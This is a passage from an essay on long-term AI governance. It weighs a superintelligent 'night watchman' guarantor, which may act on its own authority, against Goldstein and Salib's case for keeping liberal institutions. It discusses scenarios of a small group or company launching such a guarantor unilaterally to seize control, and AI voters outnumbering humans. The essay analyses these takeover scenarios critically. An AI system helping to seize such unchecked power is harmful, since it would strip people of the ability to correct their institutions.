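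Even this procedure has a serious weakness. Communities can't judge a danger that nobody will describe, but a full description would teach people how to make the fungus. The panel would have to see the evidence in secret, and everyone else would have to trust the panel.

A message takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so nightwatchmen in space couldn't wait for a vote before dealing with a new weapon. Each would have to act on its own authority for a very long time. It would also have to recognise forgeries, because someone could fake a dangerous discovery to get a rival's factories closed, or falsely report that everyone had voted for a new ban. Forethought wants updates to come from legitimate authorities, but the authority that sent a message might no longer exist when it arrived.

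The distinction between facts and rules is also less helpful for moral discoveries. Suppose researchers conclude that a common type of software can suffer. If this counts as a new fact under a ban on astronomical suffering, the guarantor may interfere in thousands of communities without a vote. If it requires a vote, the software that may be suffering can't take part. A vote is probably still the safer rule while people disagree about the evidence, but if the researchers are right, terrible suffering would continue during the delay.

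### Whether anyone would agree to it

These limits apply only if the major powers accept a guarantor. One commenter on the night-watchman essay doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, or that leaders would surrender much of their power even to prevent a rogue superintelligence.

Another objection is that countries could already make very strong commitments, for example by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a treaty. On this view, they don't because they don't know what they want to commit to, and a superintelligence wouldn't change that. The objection has some merit, but nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a small violation, while a night watchman could stop the violation.

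Even a guarantor that the powers had agreed on might not last. One commenter imagined a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers. Each founding power would be tempted to evade the council and seek a decisive advantage, so the council would have to watch its founders constantly. The commenter doubted that the arrangement would be stable for long, but thought it might lead to something better.

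A country or company with a temporary lead might also launch a guarantor alone. This would avoid the negotiations, but nobody else would have agreed to its remit or checked the system, so most of the limits above would be missing. Another commenter guessed, without offering evidence, that some people running AI projects had thought of launching one alone and could never admit it publicly.

The most acceptable version of the essay's night watchman might use only diplomacy. It could warn governments and propose settlements without taking anyone's weapons, but it could not stop Russia from invading Poland if Russia ignored its warnings.

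### The case for keeping liberal institutions

Goldstein and Salib argue that humanity doesn't need a radically new institution. They think liberalism, meaning market economies under democratic government, will remain the best system even after AI has transformed the economy and people have settled space. They note that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the whole world. They also see little reason for the many groups in a liberal society to create one, since these groups can already bind themselves through contracts, legislation and elections, for as long and as firmly as they choose.

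Goldstein and Salib's best argument against a permanent guarantor is that, because nobody can remove it, it lacks democracy's ability to correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes will matter more in the far future, when the effects of policies will be harder to predict and bad policies could last longer.

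Goldstein and Salib also worry about plans that aim for a very good future no matter the risk. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group could seize power with a 20 percent chance of reaching that threshold, while liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 percent of the best possible value. The takeover is worth only 10 percent of the best possible value on average, but it is the only plan that could reach viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which plan viatopians would choose. The example should caution anyone thinking of launching a guarantor alone.

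Their argument is weaker for disasters that leave nobody to correct the mistake. They say spillovers that affect everyone everywhere are very rare, apart from good ones such as scientific discoveries. Car accidents don't affect everyone, but an engineered plague could, and one plague might be enough to kill everyone. They also say that if ordinary people get extremely powerful weapons, leaders will have more reason to share wealth credibly. That might prevent a revolution, but it wouldn't stop one person who wanted to kill everyone.

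They would also give up some of the rules in the AI proposals. They prefer private claims to space, even if these go to whoever arrives first, over common ownership or equal shares, because owners can trade and early advantages fade. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads and that neither dominates its market today. But they acknowledge that the American government broke up Standard Oil. A company that owned a distant galaxy might have no government above it that could break it up.

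Liberal institutions would need some entrenched rules of their own. If a country has a million human voters and a company creates two million AI voters who share its opinions, the company will win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the AIs' total share of the vote or restricting how they reproduce, and expect many such rules to need constitutional protection.

They also imagine a civilisation of many self-governing planets under several levels of federation, with weaker requirements at the wider levels. The widest level would have a few ground rules for peaceful relations. This is close to Nozick's framework, and the planets would still need some way to enforce those rules on a member that broke them. The argument therefore supports keeping the guarantor's job small more than it supports replacing the guarantor. Elected governments and courts can already enforce most contracts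 and pay for public goods, so the guarantor should leave that work to them wherever they can do it.
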